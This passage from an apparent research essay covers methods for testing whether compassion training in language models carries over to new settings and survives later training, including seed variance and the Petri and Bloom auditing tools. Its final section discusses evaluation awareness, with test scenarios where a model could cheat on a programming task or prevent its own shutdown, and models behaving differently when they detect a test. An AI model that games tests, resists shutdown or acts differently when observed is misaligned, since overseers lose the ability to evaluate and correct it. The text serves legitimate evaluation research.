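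Fixing the tests in advance matters because a benchmark can drift towards the result its makers want. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed their benchmark alongside their experiments and made many comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. By contrast, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, then wrote down targets before a round of reinforcement learning meant to repair some defects. One defect was that the models often ignored a request to think in English. Compliance with that request rose by 9.1 percentage points, which could easily have passed for success without a target, but they reported that it fell short of the one they had set.

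### From familiar chats to agent tasks

Tests should change one feature of the training situation at a time. The email test of ten trained characters changed both the format and the task, so a follow-up was needed to determine which change had weakened the characters.

| Distance from the training | Example |
|---|---|
| Same subject and format | A user with a new diagnosis asks how to tell their children |
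| New subject | A landlord asks in chat how to get a tenant out quickly |
| New format | The model summarises a patient's complaint for a hospital manager |
| Agent task | While rescheduling clinic appointments, the model finds that one patient would have no way to get home |

The last two examples are both about illness so that only the format or the task changes. A final set could combine an agent task with a new subject.

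Each situation also needs a counterpart in which the kind-looking act would be wrong. For example, the patient may have already arranged a lift, and telling a relative about the appointment would break a confidence. Without these counterparts, a model that always interferes would get a perfect score. Similarly, the largest Gemma model looked suitably cautious until it was offered a good gamble.

### Putting a price on kindness

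For a model, helping is a sacrifice only if it requires something the model reliably avoids when nobody else is affected. Researchers can use the control models to find out what that is. For example, if those models consistently avoid filling in repetitive forms, the test could require the model to fill in some number of them to help the patient.

Varying both the number of forms and the benefit to the patient can reveal what the training changed. In the model of helping used earlier, the highest cost someone will accept is

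c = w × b + d

where b is the benefit, w is the weight given to another's gain, and d covers every other reason to help. The following numbers are invented. The control models fill in up to 5 forms to spare the patient an hour's wait (b = 1) and up to 8 to get them a missing medicine (b = 4).

| Models | Forms accepted for the small benefit | Forms accepted for the large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Control (w = 1, d = 4) | 5 | 8 |
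| Training raised only d, to 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Training raised only w, to 3 | 7 | 16 |

Both kinds of training produce the same result when little is at stake. Only a test with the larger benefit can distinguish a model that gives more weight to the patient from one that has learned a general habit of helping.

### Checking the measure in each setting

A score can fall between chat and agent tasks because the disposition weakened or because the measure works less well there. If s is the share of compassionate responses that a grader recognises, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as compassionate, then

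observed rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that f is 0.10 in both settings, but s is 0.90 in chat and 0.60 in agent tasks. If the models respond compassionately half the time in both, the measured rate will be 50 percent in chat and 35 percent in agent tasks, a 15-point drop caused entirely by the grader's lower s in agent tasks.

To estimate s, researchers can instruct control models to act compassionately in each setting, have people confirm that they did, and count how many of these cases the grader finds. Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom in a similar way. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, kept those instructions from the judge, and found that Bloom could distinguish nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This method probably overestimates s, because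 an instructed trait may be more obvious than a trained one.

### The transfer ratio

Two quantities can summarise the results. The first measures generalization:

transfer ratio = gain outside training / gain inside training

Both gains are differences from the control models. A ratio of 0 means the training produced no gain outside the trained domain, and a ratio of 1 means the gain carried over in full.

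In the OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues found a gain of 20.1 points on new conversations like those in training and an average gain of 9.1 points on 53 outside evaluations. The transfer ratio is 9.1 / 20.1, or about 0.45. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, the gain was 3.6 points and the ratio about 0.18.

These ratios are rough because the scales differ. The inside figure comes from one set of conversations with written criteria, while the outside figure averages tests with different tasks, graders and scoring rules, so a ten-point gain may mean much more on one test than on another. On a test where the baseline scores 0.94, a 20-point gain is impossible. Some of the outside gain may also reflect greater ability, since the trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software tasks.

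Even on a single scale, the ratio depends on where the models start. In the earlier example of advice on medicine and home repairs, when the rate on the trained subject rose from 50 to 84 percent, the rate on the untrained one rose from 31 to 55 percent, a ratio of about 0.7. When the first rate rose further, from 84 to 98 percent, the second rose from 55 to 79 percent, a ratio of about 1.7, although the rule connecting the two subjects had not changed. Converting the rates to the probit scale before dividing gives 0.63 both times, which is the slope of the line.

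Converting works only for rates. For other scores, researchers could divide each gain by a control model's gain when prompted to be compassionate, which would put the tests on a comparable scale. They should calculate a separate ratio for each distance and report the two gains beside it, because dividing by a very small inside gain can produce almost any number.

### Retention

The second quantity measures persistence:

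retention = gap after later training / gap before it

Retention is the fraction of the score gap between compassion-trained and control models that remains after both groups receive the same later training. Suppose the compassion-trained models first score 60 and the controls 40. After both groups train on 5,000 ordinary examples, they score 58 and 48. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 10, so retention is 0.5.

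The compassion-trained models lost 10 points of their advantage over the controls during later training. Testing them alone would have shown only a fall from 60 to 58, but the later training raised the controls' scores by 8 points, so the compassion-trained models would have reached 68 if they had kept their whole advantage.

The same calculation works for people, with ordinary life in place of later training. The Chinese pupils' advantage fell from 0.44 to 0.28 over a year, a retention of 0.64. For the children with mentors, retention after two years was 0.22 / 0.27, or about 0.81. Retention on the animal test can't be calculated for the animal-compassion and urban-density models, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh give only one gap. They did compare compassion towards people before and after further instruction training, which is the design needed to measure retention.

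A retention figure means little unless the kind and amount of later training are reported with it. A thorough test would include ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for an unrelated skill, and fine-tuning meant to make the model callous. For long conversations, researchers can measure the gap at the first, tenth and fiftieth reply and divide the later gaps by the first.

### The participant is the training run

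In a trial of a compassion course, each person counts as one observation, however many questions they answer. In a model experiment, each training run should likewise count as one observation, however many prompts the model answers. The claim being tested is that this kind of training makes models compassionate, and each run is one attempt to do that.

Training runs differ even when the data and settings are identical, because some choices are random, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, changing only the seed, and the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between datasets and training methods that they had been trying to explain. By then they had already built five more datasets to improve the score.

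Safety scores can also vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

A formula shows why more prompts don't solve the problem. Suppose researchers train m models in the same way and give each one n prompts. Let r be the standard deviation between runs and a the standard deviation between answers within a run. The variance of the overall average is then

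r² / m + a² / (m × n)

With a single run, m is 1 and the variance is r² + a² / n. Adding prompts shrinks a² / n towards zero but does not change r². The researchers also cannot estimate r, because one run gives only one average and estimating r requires at least two.

The table uses the Greek results, where r was about 4.4 points. If each answer is either right or wrong and about 76 percent are right, a is about 43 points. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

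| Training runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts hardly reduced the error, while spreading the original thousand prompts over five runs nearly halved it. The animal-compassion study has the same weakness. Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked each model their questions 30 times, which reduced the standard error for one model to about 0.3 points, but two models trained in nearly the same way differed by 3.5 points.

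The number of runs needed follows from the formula for the number of people in a trial. To detect a difference D with 90 percent power, each group needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × r / D)²

runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per group for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. For a gap of 11 points, like the one between the animal and urban models, the formula gives about four. It assumes that r is already known, so five or six would be safer.

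Estimating retention takes more runs than estimating a simple gap, because the gaps before and after are both uncertain. With five runs per group, the same r, and independent errors before and after, the hypothetical retention of 0.5 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

How much runs vary also depends on the behaviour. All three Greek models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but their accuracy differed. Compassion could vary as little as the language of reasoning or as much as accuracy, and a pilot study with a few runs would give a first idea of which.

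### Which runs to repeat

Repeating only the fine-tuning may miss the largest source of variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the questions testing generalization mixed the two.

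The models had finished pretraining almost equally good at predicting text, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Median accuracy on familiar questions was 89 percent, and models that never generalized did as well on these questions as models that did. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in borderline cases.

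These are tiny models learning geometry, so the size of the effect may not carry over to character. Still, five fine-tuning runs from one base model show only how reliably the training works on that model, and a broader claim needs runs from several base models. The OpenAI study reports no repeated runs, either from one base model or across several, so it can't show how much results vary between runs.

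### What models make possible

Developers can also test models in ways that are impossible with people. They can make two identical copies of a model, train one on compassion and the other on neutral chats, and compare the two. Comparing within pairs cancels out differences between starting models, so fewer runs are needed. In human trials, randomization makes groups similar only on average, and the small groups in the donation experiment with the placebo spray started far apart.

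A model also keeps no memory of a test once the conversation ends, unless someone trains it on the transcript. Researchers can therefore give it the same situation a hundred times and change only the number of forms. Repeating a situation is useful even when nothing changes, because scores can vary between runs. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scores were stable where a model nearly always or almost never showed the behaviour, and varied most where it showed the behaviour some of the time.

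Anthropic's auditing tool Petri can also go back to the middle of a conversation and continue it differently. Suppose a model reschedules the appointments without mentioning the stranded patient. On a separate branch, researchers can ask what it noticed in the records. The answer would help show whether the model overlooked the patient or saw the problem and carried on. In the waiting-room experiments, nobody could tell whether the people who stayed seated had noticed the crutches.

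Researchers can also measure inclinations that haven't yet changed what a model does. For each situation, they write a compassionate reply and an indifferent one of equal length, then calculate

margin = average log probability of the compassionate replies − average log probability of the indifferent ones

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a margin of this kind to compare the likelihoods of misaligned and aligned answers. The margin responds to small changes and doesn't require a judge for every new answer. The paper also recorded the two likelihoods separately, because the margin can change when aligned answers become less likely and misaligned ones stay as likely as before. But the margin is measured on answers that someone else wrote, which the model might never produce.

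Two models can give similar answers but respond very differently to the same later training, and their internal states may help to predict how they will respond. Yang and Park took a model that generalized poorly and trained it to imitate the outputs of one that generalized well. Their predictions of the next piece of text then matched slightly more often, but the first model's accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning stayed at 7 percent. When Yang and Park instead copied the second model's internal representation of the cities, accuracy rose to 28 percent.

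Using this to select models is harder. When a simple probe of the internal states ranked the 278 models before any fine-tuning, its top tenth contained only 7 of the 15 that later generalized best. Yang and Park also had a correct map of the cities to compare with, and nobody has one for compassion.

### Petri, Bloom and their successors

Petri automates much of such testing. An auditor model plays the user and invents the tools and their results, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target, and three judges from different developers each scored the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per target.

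Petri looks broadly for unexpected behaviour, while Bloom measures one chosen behaviour. Bloom analyses what the behaviour involves, generates scenarios, runs them and grades the results. In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which integrates Bloom, and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the model being tested inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with that software's real instructions and tools.

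| Step of the protocol | What the tools offer | What researchers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Control models | Identical settings for any two models | The matched training, repeated over several runs |
| Independent graders | Several judges, and hidden instructions kept from them | A check against people for compassion |
| Tests fixed in advance | Saved settings and, in Bloom, fixed single-turn prompts | A sealed set of longer situations |
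| Distance from training | Chats, simulated tools and real coding software | Knowledge of what the training contained |
| Costly choices | Scenarios with conflicting goals | Evidence that the model avoids the cost |
| Equal measurement | Planted traits | Planted compassion in every setting |
| Later training and long conversations | Conversations with many turns | The later training |

Gupta and colleagues tested the same model on three sets of scenarios and reported the standard deviation across them. This is a useful measure of how much results vary with the choice of scenarios, but it doesn't measure how much they vary between training runs.

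The choice of auditor can also change the result. For a trait that made a model increasingly energetic as a conversation went on, most auditors measured a difference of about 6 points on a ten-point scale between the altered and ordinary models, but GPT-5 measured about 1. Compassion-trained and control models therefore need to be tested with the same auditors, preferably more than one. Petri's auditor also generates different records and replies each time, so two runs of the same scenario may differ in ways that affect the results. For the clinic task, it would be better to give every model the same prewritten appointment records.

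Another difficulty is that the standard measures mostly count misconduct. Among the dimensions on which Petri 2.0 scored models, a higher score was better only for "admirable". A model can avoid deceit, sabotage and flattery and still fail to notice a patient who needs help. Anthropic also warns that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give the behaviour a chance to appear. A treated-minus-control gap works well despite this limitation, but a transfer ratio between two sets of scenarios works only if both sets give the behaviour similar chances to appear.

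### Cost

If five compassion runs and five control runs are each tested before and after one kind of later training, there are 20 models to test. With Petri 2.0's settings, this takes 7,240 conversations and produces 21,720 scores. Each additional kind of later training adds ten models.

For large models, training is usually the greater obstacle. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning is expensive, and it used three seeds itself. The variance formula can help to divide a budget. If one training run costs as much as K graded answers, the most efficient number of prompts per run is

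n = (a / r) × √K

With the Greek values for a and r, n is about 970 if a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, and about 9,700 if it costs as much as a million. Beyond n answers, money is better spent on another run.

A developer that can afford only one run of its largest model could repeat the full experiment on small models and use the variation between those runs as a rough guide. Large models may vary more or less than small ones, but this would still be better than comparing two single runs as if the variation were zero.

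### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits every version of this protocol. A control group removes part of the problem. If recognising a test raises every model's score by 10 points, the gap between the trained and control groups stays the same. But compassion training might teach a model to recognise tests of compassion, which would widen the gap only during tests.

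Researchers can check for this by making the same situation more realistic and seeing whether the gap shrinks. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism with a "realism win rate". A judge model compares a transcript from a test with one from real use and guesses which is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs it gets wrong, so 50 percent would mean it can't tell them apart.

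In Petri tests where a model could cheat on a programming task, the win rate rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic tests. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge still identified most of the tests, so they would not have revealed a model that changes its behaviour only when convinced that a situation is real.

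Some situations look like tests however carefully researchers build them. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real system prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 percent, and then adding the real prompts and tools raised it to only 19.3 percent. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations when they were harmful or strange. A compassion test may raise the same suspicion, because a person in distress who appears during a routine task can look planted.

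Making the person less conspicuous has a drawback too. Petri 2.0 combined rewritten scenarios with a filter that sends back implausible messages, which cut verbal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. But some models then missed the opportunities for misconduct, which came later and among more mundane material. A scenario cannot test misconduct if the model misses the opportunity, but overlooking someone in need may be a real failure in a test of compassion, provided that the control models had an equal chance to notice.

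In a later method, the auditor revises each message several times and the target model chooses the most realistic version. This tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested, though the rate stayed below 50 percent. Worrying behaviour then rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5, so greater realism doesn't change every model's behaviour in the same direction. Researchers testing a compassion-trained model should therefore report the gap at each level of realism and the win rate at the most realistic level reached.
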